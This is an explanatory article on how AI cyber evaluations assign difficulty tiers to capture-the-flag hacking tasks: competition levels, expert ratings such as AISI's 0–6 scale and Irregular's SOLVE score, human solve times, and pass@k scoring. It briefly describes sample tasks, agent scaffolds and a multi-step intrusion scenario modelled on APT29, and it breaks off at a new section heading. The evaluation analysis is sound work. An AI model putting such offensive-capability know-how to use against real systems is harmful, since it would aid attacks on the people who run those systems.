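# How difficulty tiers are assigned to hacking tasks in AI evaluations: competition level, expert rating and human solve records

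## What does a difficulty tier say about a hacking task?

AI developers and government institutes measure how well AI models can hack by giving them practice targets to break into. They usually sort these tasks into named difficulty tiers and report how a model does in each. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model succeeds on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, and that no model could complete any of them before April 2025.

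The 73% comes from counting successes, but the label "expert-level" comes from how much skill and experience a human would need for the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines an apprentice task as one that needs less than a year of experience, and an expert task as one that typically needs more than ten. The label doesn't describe anything the model did, and it can be assigned without watching a person do the task. The government's press summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gives the expert requirement as "up to 10 years", which turns a minimum into a maximum.

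### Capture-the-flag tasks

The 73% figure comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. A CTF is a hacking contest or exercise in which solving a task reveals a secret string, the flag, that proves success. The first widely recognised CTF took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in 1996, and universities, companies and military academies now use them for teaching and training. In one common format, the organisers publish a set of independent tasks, each worth points, and teams solve as many as they can before time runs out. CTF tasks suit AI testing because a program can check the flag, so nobody has to judge whether the attack worked.

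An easy example is a 10-point task from picoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs for school students. CTFtime's *picoCTF Mod 26 Write Up* gives the full solution. The player gets a string of gibberish that starts with "cvpbPGS" and an opening brace, along with a one-line hint asking whether they know ROT13. ROT13 is a cipher that replaces every letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. It turns "cvpbPGS" into "picoCTF", which is how flags in that contest begin. The player decodes the whole string and submits it for the points. The write-up's author wrote a short script for the decoding, but a free online decoder would have worked.

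Few CTF tasks are this simple. *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of 40 tasks that Zhang, Perry and colleagues collected from four contests, describes a range from "toy" puzzles to accurate simulations of professional hacking. One of its tasks is a website whose files contain a leaked password and whose second login check accepts the value "true" in place of a one-time code. The player has to find both faults and use them together.

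Contests also sort tasks by subject. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document for two freely downloadable models, gives fairly standard definitions. In web tasks, the player attacks flawed software over a network to get a flag stored on the machine running it. In reverse engineering, the player takes apart a finished program to find the weakness that leads to the flag. In binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", the player finds an input that makes a running program misbehave and release the flag. In cryptography tasks, like the picoCTF one, encryption hides or protects the flag. Many contests also include forensics, where the player recovers the flag from traces such as a disk image or a recording of network traffic.

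### How a model attempts one

A language model can only produce text, so testers build a program around it, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it act. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it on a computer stocked with hacking tools and returns the output as text. The model reads the output and writes its next command, and this repeats until it submits the flag or reaches a limit. In the tests for the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the limit was 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. A model working in such a loop is called an agent, and it can run without a human. Anthropic reports that its model Claude solved 19 of the 20 tasks in one 2025 contest after the researcher in charge started the script 32 minutes late and went back to moving into a new apartment.

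The same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers run several attempts and then have to decide how to add them up. AISI's 73% is an average success rate over five runs. OpenAI has preferred pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. Testers often run more attempts than k and calculate the figure from all of them. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, give the usual formula. If n attempts at a task include c successes, then for that task

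pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. The tester then averages the result over all tasks.

The choice of k makes a large difference to the score. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI ran 16 attempts per task and reported pass@12. A task that a model solves in just one of those 16 attempts has an average success rate of about 6%, but its pass@12 is 1 − 455/1820, or 75%. With two successes, it is 95%. Testers use different values of k. Wei and colleagues list 3 for *Cybench*, 10 for the joint British and American government test of OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model can therefore score high in the "professional" tier whether it solves such tasks reliably or only occasionally.

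Testers also set a token budget, which caps how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the model may use on one attempt. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per run on its two lower tiers and 50 million on its two upper ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in one suite on every attempt. When AISI lifted the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. The number of tokens needed also depends on the scaffold. To reach a 25% success rate on one set of tasks, AISI's best scaffold needed about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used. The tasks' tiers stayed the same in these comparisons, so a score for a tier describes a model with a particular scaffold, budget and way of counting.

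Even an expert-level CTF task tests a few skills in isolation. To test longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must complete many steps in sequence. The newest models do well on these too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run.

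### Three ways to assign a tier

The quickest way to label a task is to give it the competition level of the contest it came from, meaning the contest's intended audience, such as high-school students, college students or professionals. The *GPT-4o System Card* describes its 172 tasks as coming from high-school, collegiate and professional CTFs. Zhang and colleagues list all four of their source contests as "Professional". Tasks often also have an organiser's label, which is the points or easy-to-hard mark that the contest's organisers gave them, like the 10 points in the picoCTF example.

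A tester can instead use an expert rating, in which a security specialist reads the task and judges what it requires. OpenAI's 2025 model card uses the same three tier names (high school, collegiate and professional), but an in-house cybersecurity expert decided which level of knowledge and skill each task needed. AISI's four tiers are also defined by the skill and experience required.

Solve records are data on how many of the people who attempted a task solved it and how long they took. Zhang and colleagues use first solve time, which is how long the first human team in the contest took to solve the task. It ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes across their 40 tasks. Other testers get a timed baseline by recruiting experts to do the task under controlled conditions. AISI has done this for over a third of the tasks in its narrow suite, which has self-contained targets, and uses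 experts' time estimates for the rest.

### Four things "difficulty" can mean

These methods do not all measure the same thing, because "difficulty" covers at least four quantities.

The time a task takes can differ greatly from the experience it requires. The longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes a human expert 12 hours, even though a task may require a decade of experience.

Another measure of difficulty is the share of people who solve a task. *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of tasks about attacking AI systems, lists this share and the solving time in separate columns. Of the 768 people who tried a task called "extractor", 212 (28%) solved it, and the human solving time is 18.7 hours. Only 6% solved "turtle", while 80% solved "puppeteer1". The share depends on the reference population, the group of people against whom a task counts as easy or hard. About 14% of the human teams solved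 the hardest task in one of the contests that Anthropic entered. The figure would presumably have been lower for the same task if the teams had been beginners.

The third quantity is the skill or years of experience that a task requires, and AISI uses it to define its levels. The fourth is the kind of person whom the task's author or the contest expects to succeed. These two can differ because a contest for one group can contain tasks that suit another. For example, picoCTF is for high-school students, but Anthropic describes its tasks as ranging from beginner to expert level.

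Two invented tasks show that the time a task takes can be a poor guide to the expertise it requires, and so can the level of its contest. In the first, the player gets a week of recorded traffic from an office network, with the flag split into forty pieces, each hidden in a different ordinary file. Each piece takes ten minutes to find, so the whole task takes nearly seven hours, but it requires only a first course in computing. A company sets this task in a contest for working security staff. In the second, the player gets one short encrypted message. The cipher has an obscure flaw that only a handful of specialists know about. One of them could read the message in fifteen minutes, but anyone else could spend all weekend on it without success. A teacher sets this task as a bonus question in a high-school contest.

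| What "difficulty" means | Forty hidden pieces | Obscure cipher flaw | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for someone who can do it | Almost 7 hours | 15 minutes | Hidden pieces |
| Share of entrants who succeed | 60% | 1% | Cipher flaw |
| Experience required | Under a year | Over ten years | Cipher flaw |
| Kind of person expected to succeed | Professional | High-school student | Hidden pieces |

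All four rows are correct, but two of them disagree with the other two. A tester who goes by competition level would label the dull task "professional" and the cipher "high school". An expert who rates the experience required would do roughly the reverse. A timed baseline would match the competition level, though for an unrelated reason.

*BRIDGE* (2026), a study on predicting how long tasks take humans, treats a task's difficulty label as separate from the time and expertise the task requires. It used a language model to estimate the time for each *Cybench* task. The model receives the difficulty label and must estimate the minutes and the level of expertise separately. The paper's instructions to the model describe the label as "a hint" that "may not reflect actual time required".

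### What the tiers are for

Developers and governments use tiers because a success rate alone doesn't show which attackers a model could help or replace. OpenAI compares its CTF results with thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks and limits the risk of severe harm from its models. It has stopped reporting high-school tasks because they are too easy to reveal anything about that risk. AISI tracks cyber progress to help governments prepare, and works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. Anthropic has banned a user with limited coding ability who was developing malware with Claude. If a model can do apprentice-level work, a person with no training can use it to do that work too, and if it can do expert-level work, a criminal group may no longer need to recruit an expert. Both conclusions assume that the tier describes skill.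 If the testers had sorted their tasks by time alone, a high score in the top tier would show that the model saves an attacker many hours of work. That would be useful to know, but some of the work might be like finding the forty hidden pieces, which a patient beginner could have done without a model.

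## What does the source competition reveal about a task's difficulty?

To label tasks by competition level, a tester finds a contest whose organisers have published their tasks, copies the ones that still run, and looks up whom the contest was for. The tester then gives every task that level, without needing to read it. For example, every task from a contest for high-school students becomes a high-school task.

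Three public benchmarks cover the three usual levels. InterCode-CTF has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a school contest, and NYU CTF Bench has 200 tasks from CSAW, a yearly contest that New York University runs for students. *Cybench* (Zhang et al.) classes the first as high-school level and the second as university level because of their source contests, and presents its own tasks as the first open set at professional level.

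Before choosing any tasks for *Cybench*, Zhang and colleagues narrowed their search to competitions with professional-level tasks. They kept only those from 2022 to 2024, to reduce the chance that the solutions were in models' training data. They then scored these competitions on how many tasks still worked, how easy the tasks were to run and how good the published solutions were. They took 17 tasks from Cyber Apocalypse 2024, run by the company Hack The Box; 12 from SekaiCTF and 9 from GlacierCTF, each run by a group that also plays in CTFs; and 2 from HKCERT CTF, run by a government organiser in Hong Kong.

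All four contests are labeled "professional", and their 40 tasks fall into six categories: 16 cryptography, 8 web, 6 reverse engineering, 4 forensics, 2 binary exploitation and 4 miscellaneous. Someone who tests websites for a living may never have attacked a cipher, so the label can't mean that every working professional could solve every task.

### Why a tester would take over the level

Labelling tasks by their source competition takes very little work. Four decisions, one per contest, label all of *Cybench*, and a single decision labels all of InterCode-CTF. Expert rating takes far more work. When the American and British government AI institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model, the British reviewers considered 47 tasks under nine areas of skill each, which comes to 423 decisions (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Fifteen of those tasks came from CSAW, so a single decision could have labelled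 all fifteen "university".

Basing tiers on the source competition's level also gives a developer little room to influence the result. A developer that rates its own tasks could, without meaning to, put the ones its model fails in the top tier and the ones its model solves in lower tiers. If it uses the competition's level instead, it can only choose which competitions to include, and each choice covers a whole batch of tasks.

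Outsiders can also check the label, because a contest has named organisers, a website and usually a public scoreboard. A reader who doubts that a task is "collegiate" can look up who held the event and for whom. Private sets don't allow this. Zhang and colleagues point out that the CTF sets of OpenAI and AISI are not open, so others can't readily run them. The drawback of public tasks is that a model can learn from them. When OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss specially for hacking, it used the collegiate tasks as training material and then had to leave that version out of its collegiate results.

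Finally, the level refers to a real event, and the competitors left records that a tester can use later to check the label's accuracy. The event also limits how wrong the label can be for the set as a whole, because a school contest would soon run out of entrants if no school student could solve any of its tasks.

### OpenAI's three levels, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* that the model, with ten attempts at each of the 172 tasks, solved 19% of the high-school tasks, 0% of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. One percent of the professional tasks is one task, or two at most, so these results can't show whether the collegiate or professional level was harder for the model. The card's description of where the tasks came from suggests that each task took its level from its competition, and Zhang and colleagues interpreted the levels as a distinction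 between competitions.

OpenAI's later documents describe expert rating instead. The April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini uses the same three tier names and the same in-house rating as the gpt-oss card. It also adds a condition that does not come from the contests: every collegiate and professional task, and most high-school ones, had to involve at least two chained exploitation steps and could not be solvable just by copying a textbook example. With 12 attempts per task, o3 solved 89% of the high-school tasks, 68% of the collegiate ones and 59% of the professional ones. OpenAI may have changed its method after the GPT-4o card, or only described it more fully in the later one. Either way, "collegiate" in the 2025 card is a difficulty rating and does not mean that a task came from a college contest.

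In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* system card kept the three levels but introduced a new set of tasks, which drew on more recent contests and left out tasks that had proved trivial. Models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set, and OpenAI warned that the scores were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's CTF result rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, but its summary of the result doesn't name the competition level or the task set. OpenAI had replaced the tasks since o3's results in April, so comparing the two models' scores would misleadingly make GPT-5 look like a far weaker hacker than o3, whose lowest score was 59%, on professional tasks.

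After that, OpenAI dropped the levels one by one, starting with the easiest. It had already stopped reporting high-school results by August 2025. In December, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gave results only for professional tasks because models had become so capable, although its overview table still described the test as covering all three levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had retired its internal CTF test because models had saturated it, meaning that they scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Scores on the professional tasks had risen from 1% to near the maximum in about two years, though OpenAI changed the tasks at least once in that time.

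### Two minutes and 25 hours in the same tier

If a contest's level indicates how hard each of its tasks is, tasks with the same level should be roughly equal in difficulty. *Cybench* offers a test of this because its 40 tasks all have the same level and a first solve time. US AISI and UK AISI list times ranging from 2 minutes for LootStash, a reverse-engineering task, to 1,494 minutes for robust-cbc, a cryptography task, which is about 750 times as long.

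Solve times vary widely even without the two extremes. Teams solved 11 of the 40 tasks within 11 minutes and 21 within an hour, but took more than two hours on another 11. Without robust-cbc, the longest time would be 454 minutes, still 227 times the shortest.

There are some reasons to be careful with these figures. A first solve time belongs to the fastest of hundreds or thousands of teams, so an ordinary entrant would need longer than 2 minutes for LootStash. The two institutes also warn that the times may not be directly comparable between contests, because team sizes differ and because the times for one of the four contests cover only its top eight teams. And Zhang and colleagues wanted a wide range. They picked tasks whose times rise fairly smoothly from very short to very long, so the proportions in *Cybench* are not those of the contests themselves. But they could only pick what was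 there, and each of the three larger contests had both quick and slow tasks to offer:

| Contest | Tasks in *Cybench* | Teams in the contest | Shortest first solve (minutes) | Median (minutes) | Longest (minutes) | Solved within 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Apocalypse 2024 | 17 | 4,493 | 2 | 42 | 368 | 7 |
| SekaiCTF 2022 and 2023 | 12 | 981 | 11 | 155 | 1,494 | 1 |
| GlacierCTF 2023 | 9 | 831 | 5 | 45 | 159 | 3 |
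| HKCERT CTF | 2 | Over 500 | 32 | 42 | 52 | 0 |

Problems with comparing contests can't explain the spread inside one of them. In Cyber Apocalypse alone, the longest time is 184 times the shortest.

One of its quick tasks, Dynastic, is similar to the picoCTF puzzle. Each letter shifts by its position in the message instead of by 13 places, so the first letter stays where it is, the second moves one place, the third moves two, and so on. The organisers gave players the short encryption program, so a player can read it and reverse the shifts to get the flag. The first team to solve it took 9 minutes. By competition level, Dynastic is a professional task and the picoCTF puzzle is a high-school one. Dynastic would probably not count even as collegiate under OpenAI's 2025 rule, which requires two chained steps.

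Even if a competition level is meant to describe a whole set of tasks rather than each task, a model's score still depends on which tasks the tester picked. Suppose a model solves every task that human teams solved within 11 minutes and fails all the others. It would score 28% on *Cybench*, 41% on only the 17 tasks from Cyber Apocalypse, and 8% on only the 12 from SekaiCTF. All three figures would correctly report its success on "professional-level CTF tasks". The best agent in the original 2024 experiments was similar to this hypothetical model. It solved seven of the 40 tasks without help, and none of the seven had taken human teams longer than 11 minutes.

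The published sets may also leave out the hardest contest tasks. Every task in *Cybench* has a first solve time, so at least one team must have solved each one. Tasks that no team solved are therefore missing from the set.

### Who enters, and in which round

Organisers write some tasks that nearly everyone can do, some that only a few can do, and a good number in between. If a contest with 4,493 teams had only six-hour tasks, most teams would score no points and might not come back. With only ten-minute tasks, hundreds of teams would tie for first place.

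A school contest also needs hard tasks to keep its strongest entrants busy, so the three levels must overlap. The hardest tasks at picoCTF will be harder than Dynastic, even though the tier names suggest otherwise.

Open competitions usually draw entrants from outside their intended audience. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, report that their own AI agent took part in picoCTF 2024, a high-school contest, and finished in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 teams. At the other end of the scale, the 4,493 teams in Cyber Apocalypse are unlikely to have all been professionals. Organisers who expect such a varied field will include some tasks that suit beginners.

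The teams at a high-school contest may include university students, hobbyists and people with jobs in security, as well as people who signed up, looked at one task and left. The contest's name doesn't show the proportions, so doing better than three quarters of the teams doesn't necessarily mean doing better than three quarters of high-school students.

A contest's level is also less informative when the contest has several rounds. CSAW starts with an online qualifying round that anyone can enter, and the best student teams go on to a final. The qualifying round needs plenty of tasks that a first-year student can solve, because its field is large and very mixed. Easy tasks are of little use in the final, since every team there would solve them. NYU CTF Bench contains tasks from both rounds. A tester who labels tasks by the contest's level calls all of them collegiate, although labeling them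 "qualifying round" or "final" would have been more informative and no more work.

### The organiser's label

Some contest organisers also label the difficulty of each task. These labels are finer than the competition level and just as easy for a tester to reuse. CSAW has traditionally given each task a fixed number of points, with more points for harder tasks. Hack The Box labels tasks as very easy, easy, medium, hard or insane. DownUnderCTF, an Australian contest, uses beginner, easy, medium and hard.

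Organisers' difficulty labels for individual tasks provide much of the information that is missing from the competition level. Hack The Box put Dynastic in its lowest band, so a tester who had copied both the organiser's label and the contest's level would have recorded a "very easy" task from a "professional" contest, which a reader could have understood.

The person who wrote the task usually assigns its difficulty label, sometimes after colleagues have tried it, and before any entrant has seen it. The label is therefore a forecast. The writer knows best what the intended solution involves, but someone who already knows the trick finds it hard to judge how long other people will take to find it.

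However, people may not solve a task the way its author intended. Authors overlook shortcuts, and a task meant to take a day can turn out to be solvable in five minutes. AI models find shortcuts too. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to succeed at Leaked Token, a scenario in one of its simulated networks, and that it did so through an attack path the designers had not intended. Leaked Token is a cyber range scenario, not a contest task, but contest authors face the same problem. A fixed label describes the difficulty of the route the author had in mind, and it stays the same after somebody finds an easier one.

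Organisers' labels also have no common unit. A 500-point task is meant to be harder than the 100-point tasks in the same contest, but probably not five times as hard, and 500 points at CSAW doesn't correspond to any particular number at picoCTF. Verbal labels have the same problem. "Hard" is the top band at DownUnderCTF and the second from the top at Hack The Box, and in both places it means hard for the people those organisers expected. A benchmark that pools tasks from several contests therefore can't treat their labels as equivalent. That is one reason to want a measure such as first solve time, which is at least in minutes everywhere. Zhang and colleagues say their set has "objective difficulties" on the basis of first solve times.

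### When the points fall

In many contests, the points are not a forecast at all. Every task starts at the same high value, and the value drops as more teams solve it. The contest software CTFd, for instance, offers this rule:

V = V₀ − (V₀ − V₁) × (s / d)²

Here V₀ is the task's starting value, V₁ is its minimum value, s is the number of teams that have solved it after the first one, and d is the number of such solves at which the value reaches V₁. After that, the value stays at V₁.

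Suppose that every task starts at 500 points and can fall to 100, and that d is 50. After ten further solves, a task is worth 500 − 400 × (10/50)², or 484 points. After 25 it is worth 400, and after 50 it is worth 100. The value falls slowly at first and then faster, so a few early solves don't take much off a hard task. Organisers like such rules because they no longer have to guess what each task should be worth. If they misjudge a task or miss a shortcut in it, the entrants' solves correct its value.

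Every task starts the contest at 500 points, so the starting value gives no information about difficulty. The final value is calculated from the number of solves, and someone who knows the rule can work backwards from it. For example, a task that finished on 400 points lost 100 of the 400 points it could lose, or a quarter. The square root of a quarter is a half, and half of 50 is 25, so 25 teams solved the task after the first, making 26 in total. The final value belongs with solve records because no organiser chose it, even if a spreadsheet lists it in the same column as the points another contest's author assigned by guessing.

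A task's final points are also a rather poor record of how many teams solved it. Under this rule, a task with 26 solves would finish on 400 points both in a contest with 50 teams, where that is about half the field, and at Cyber Apocalypse, where it is 0.6%. Tasks with 51 and 2,000 solves would both finish on the minimum of 100. Testers who have the number of solves and the number of teams should use those and ignore the points. If they have only the points, they need to find out whether the values were fixed or fell during the contest and, if they fell, whether the published figure is from the beginning or the end.

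## How do security experts rate the skill a task requires?

A security specialist can rate a task without competition results by studying it, usually with the solution at hand. Testers differ in what they ask the specialist. In 2024, AISI asked what level of skill a task required in each of several fields. Irregular, an evaluation company that supplies hacking tasks to AI developers, asks a fixed set of questions about the task and calculates a score from the answers.

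### AISI's scale from 0 to 6

In their December 2024 joint report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI list nine domains of skill: finding vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use), exploiting them, social engineering, writing malicious code, network operations, mastery of operating systems, knowledge of critical national infrastructure, planning an attack, and carrying out a long one. For each task, reviewers decide which domains it tests and assign it a level in each.

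| Level | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No skill | No cybersecurity skill in this domain |
| 1 | Technical non-expert | Little or no security knowledge, but some technical expertise, like a software engineer |
| 2 | Apprentice | 1–3 years of professional security experience |
| 3 | Practitioner | 3–10 years |
| 4 | Expert | A veteran with deep knowledge of different domains |
| 5 | Moderately resourced nation state | No further definition |
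| 6 | Well-resourced nation state | No further definition |

The person who wrote a task, or who adapted it from the CSAW contest, proposed its levels. One in-house cybersecurity researcher then adjusted the proposals to make them consistent across all 47 tasks. For the 15 CSAW tasks, the reviewers also had information about how the contest's entrants had done. Those ratings therefore partly reflect solve records, so their agreement with the contest's results would be weak evidence that the ratings are accurate.

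Levels 1 to 4 of the scale describe one person, while levels 5 and 6 describe a government, which has money and staff as well as skill. A government could complete some tasks by assigning fifty practitioners to them, so a level 6 task might not require anyone more skilled than a level 4 task does. This problem didn't arise in the o1 test because none of its tasks was rated above level 4. Only two were rated level 4, and most were level 1 or 2. AISI considers automated tests for levels 5 and 6 inherently difficult to build.

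### A profile instead of a tier

In AISI's Chroot Jail task, the agent has to break out of a chroot jail, a Linux arrangement that lets a program see only one part of the computer's file system. The reviewers rated the task 2 for exploiting vulnerabilities, 2 for operating systems and 1 for network operations. This means it takes an apprentice's skill with exploits and Linux, but no more knowledge of networks than a software engineer might have.

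Counting Chroot Jail as an "apprentice-level task" requires reducing these three numbers to one. AISI can skip this step when it reports results for a single domain, since the task counts as apprentice level under exploitation and non-expert level under network operations. But the report's summary also gives o1 one overall score for apprentice-level tasks, and AISI did not publish the rule behind that score.

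The choice of rule affects how the report's two other tasks with mixed profiles are rated: DNS Cache Poisoning, with levels of 1, 1 and 2, and Remote Code Execution, with levels of 2, 1, 1 and 1. If the highest level decides, all three tasks are apprentice level. If the reviewers average the levels and round, only Chroot Jail, with an average of 1.67, is apprentice level.

Taking the highest level seems more sensible, because a person who lacks any one of the necessary skills gets stuck, however easy the rest of the task is. But this rule probably still understates the difficulty of tasks like Chroot Jail, because people who have reached apprentice level in both exploits and operating systems must be rarer than people who have reached it in either one.

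The published scores don't show which rule AISI used. The summary gives o1 a pass@10 of 46% on apprentice-level tasks, but the results section gives 36% for 13 tasks. Six solves out of 13 would be 46%, while no whole number of solves out of 13 gives 36%. Since 36% is also o1's score for apprentice-level vulnerability discovery alone, the results section may have used that score by mistake.

Profiles have their own drawback when testers use them to score a model by domain. An agent that understands networks but can't escape the jail fails the task, and the failure also counts against its network skills. AISI acknowledges this bias and reduces it by including some tasks that test only one domain, but nearly all its operating-system tasks also required other skills.

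### The SOLVE score

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, publishes more of its method for combining several judgements into one number. Its *Introducing SOLVE* presents a difficulty score from 0 to 10 for tasks that require finding a flaw in code and writing an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. The company wants to be able to report, for example, that a model reliably solves tasks at level 3, struggles at level 5 and fails at level 7, without first paying people to attempt every task.

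The evaluator makes eleven judgements about the task, and formulas turn them into four component scores, each also from 0 to 10.

| Component | What the evaluator judges |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How hard the code is to make readable and to understand, how long it is, and how much of it is open to attack |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaw is, how many classes of bug the task includes, and whether the flaw sits in one function or depends on several programs interacting |
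| Exploit development | How hard the core of the attack is to write, how many techniques it needs, and how hard it is to deliver |
| Expert knowledge | How much specialised knowledge the task needs, for example in cryptography, beyond what any security researcher would have |

The same bug can get different scores in different tasks. It is harder to find in 50,000 lines of code than in 50, and a hint makes the task easier. Breaking into the vulnerable program is enough if it runs with full control of the machine, but if it runs as a user with few rights, the attacker also has to gain more rights afterwards.

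Irregular divides the total into four bands:

- Easy (0.0 to 3.9): a newcomer to security research can solve it.
- Medium (4.0 to 6.9): an experienced researcher can.
- Hard (7.0 to 8.9): an expert researcher can.
- Expert (9.0 to 10.0): it usually requires top skills.

To join the four component scores, Irregular uses a variation of a smooth maximum. The result of such a function stays close to the largest input, but rises somewhat when the other inputs are high too. The exact component formulas are in a separate specification. However, Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a short notice about an extended version of the score, states that both versions join their scores in the same way, and the company has published the formula for the extended one:

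S = ln(exp(c₁) + exp(c₂) + … + exp(cₙ) − (n − 1))

Here c₁ to cₙ are the component scores and n is the number of components. Taking exponentials makes each extra point worth about 2.7 times as much as the last, so the highest score dominates the sum. The logarithm then returns the result to the original scale. A component with a score of 0 adds 1 to the sum, because exp(0) is 1, and subtracting n − 1 at the end cancels this out. If every component is 0, the total is ln(1), which is 0.

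The following scores are invented. One task is a short program with an obscure flaw in its encryption, and the other is a longer program that is moderately difficult in every respect.

| Invented task | Code analysis | Vulnerability discovery | Exploit development | Expert knowledge | Average | Smooth maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure encryption flaw | 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| Moderate throughout | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 7.4 |

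The smooth maximum ranks the encryption flaw as harder than the second task, whereas an average would do the reverse. The smooth maximum's ranking reflects the fact that someone who doesn't know the necessary cryptography can't make up for it by reading code quickly. The encryption flaw's three lower scores add less than a tenth of a point to its total. No component stands out in the second task, but together they raise the total from 6 to 7.4, which moves the task from medium to hard. Four scores of 10 would give 11.4 under this formula, but SOLVE stops at 10, so the original must differ in some detail, perhaps by including a cap.

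### What SOLVE can't score

Version 0.5 of SOLVE covers only tasks in which the player can see the code. It leaves out attacks on websites whose code is hidden, as well as forensics, malware writing, simulated networks and pure reverse engineering. Irregular tried SOLVE on some reverse-engineering tasks anyway, setting vulnerability discovery to zero, and some of the scores were odd.

SOLVE also can't rate a flaw by itself. Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software, has no SOLVE score because its difficulty depends on what the attacker can see and is trying to achieve. A 2014 contest task that required exploiting Heartbleed to get a flag can be scored.

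The more serious gap is unknown flaws. An evaluator has to know what a flaw is to judge how hard it is to find, so Irregular excludes any task that requires finding a new one. Finding new flaws is among the most dangerous things a model could do, but a rater can judge how hard one was to find only after somebody has found it.

### SOLVE+ and longer attacks

Finding and exploiting flaws is only part of a real attack. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a fuller article with the same title as the notice, adds four capabilities to the two in the original score: gathering intelligence, avoiding detection, social engineering, and planning the whole operation. Irregular left out malware writing because it considers most of it ordinary programming, whereas AISI had made malicious code one of its nine domains.

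Scenario designers first split the scenario into steps. For each step, they score five of the six capabilities and use the formula above to combine these into one step score. A step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for avoiding detection gets 3.2. They then combine the step scores with the same formula and add one-fifth of the planning score, which counts once for the whole scenario. The total can exceed 10, although Irregular knows of no existing test that scores that high.

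Irregular's example is a ten-step scenario modelled on APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. A victim opens what looks like a harmless document, and the attacker copies whatever data is within reach. If the victim seems valuable, the attacker switches to a tool that is harder to detect, steals passwords and uses them to enter a second computer. The whole scenario scores 5.4. Entering the second computer is the hardest step and scores 3.4, while collecting data there scores 0.8.

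Every step is in the easy band, but the scenario as a whole is medium. The planning score of 4.2 accounts for about 0.8 of the two extra points, and the other 1.2 come from adding up ten steps.

This addition can make a tedious task look like a demanding one. In an invented example, the task is to find forty pieces of a flag in a week of network traffic. The formula gives a score of 1 if the task's author treats the whole search as one step, but 4.2, before any planning is counted, if the author treats each piece as a step with a score of 1. The higher score would make it a task for an experienced researcher. Irregular recommends splitting a scenario so that each step centres on one capability, which would probably make the search a single step, but the author decides how to split it.

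Irregular warns that the total is coarse and reports the individual steps alongside it. The steps show which parts of the attack are difficult, and a tester can compare those with the parts where a model gets stuck.

### Easy, medium and hard at Google DeepMind

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, describe how Google DeepMind tested one model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 50 private tasks from Irregular. The tasks had four levels, which came from expert judgement and a comparison with public tasks:

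- Strawman tasks check that the model can follow simple instructions.
- Easy tasks use common flaws in new settings, and a practitioner with limited experience can solve them.
- Medium tasks take several steps, such as combining two exploits.
- Hard tasks require several insights and a difficult implementation, and can challenge even experienced practitioners.

Irregular defines its own levels in almost the same words, with a fifth level called expert, and bases them on ranges of the SOLVE score. Google's labels are therefore probably coarser versions of SOLVE scores, at least for the tasks that SOLVE covers. The set also included simulated networks and tasks about avoiding detection, which the published version leaves out.

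The definitions of easy and hard refer to a person's experience, but the definition of medium refers to the number of steps. A task with three simple steps therefore counts as medium, even if a practitioner with limited experience could solve it.

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved both strawman tasks, 4 of 8 easy tasks, 4 of 28 medium tasks and 1 of 12 hard tasks. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests turning such results into a single level by plotting the success rate against difficulty, picking a threshold such as 10%, and finding the difficulty at which the success rate falls below it.

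Gemini's success rates were 100%, 50%, 14% and 8%, so a 10% threshold would make it a medium-level model. If the experts had given a hard rating to one of the four medium tasks it solved, its success rate on hard tasks would have been 2 out of 13, or 15%, and it would have passed the threshold at every level. A different rating for one task would have raised the model's level from medium to hard with no change in its performance. Testers can reduce this problem by including more tasks at each level and reporting all the success rates alongside the model's level.

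### The same bands at Anthropic

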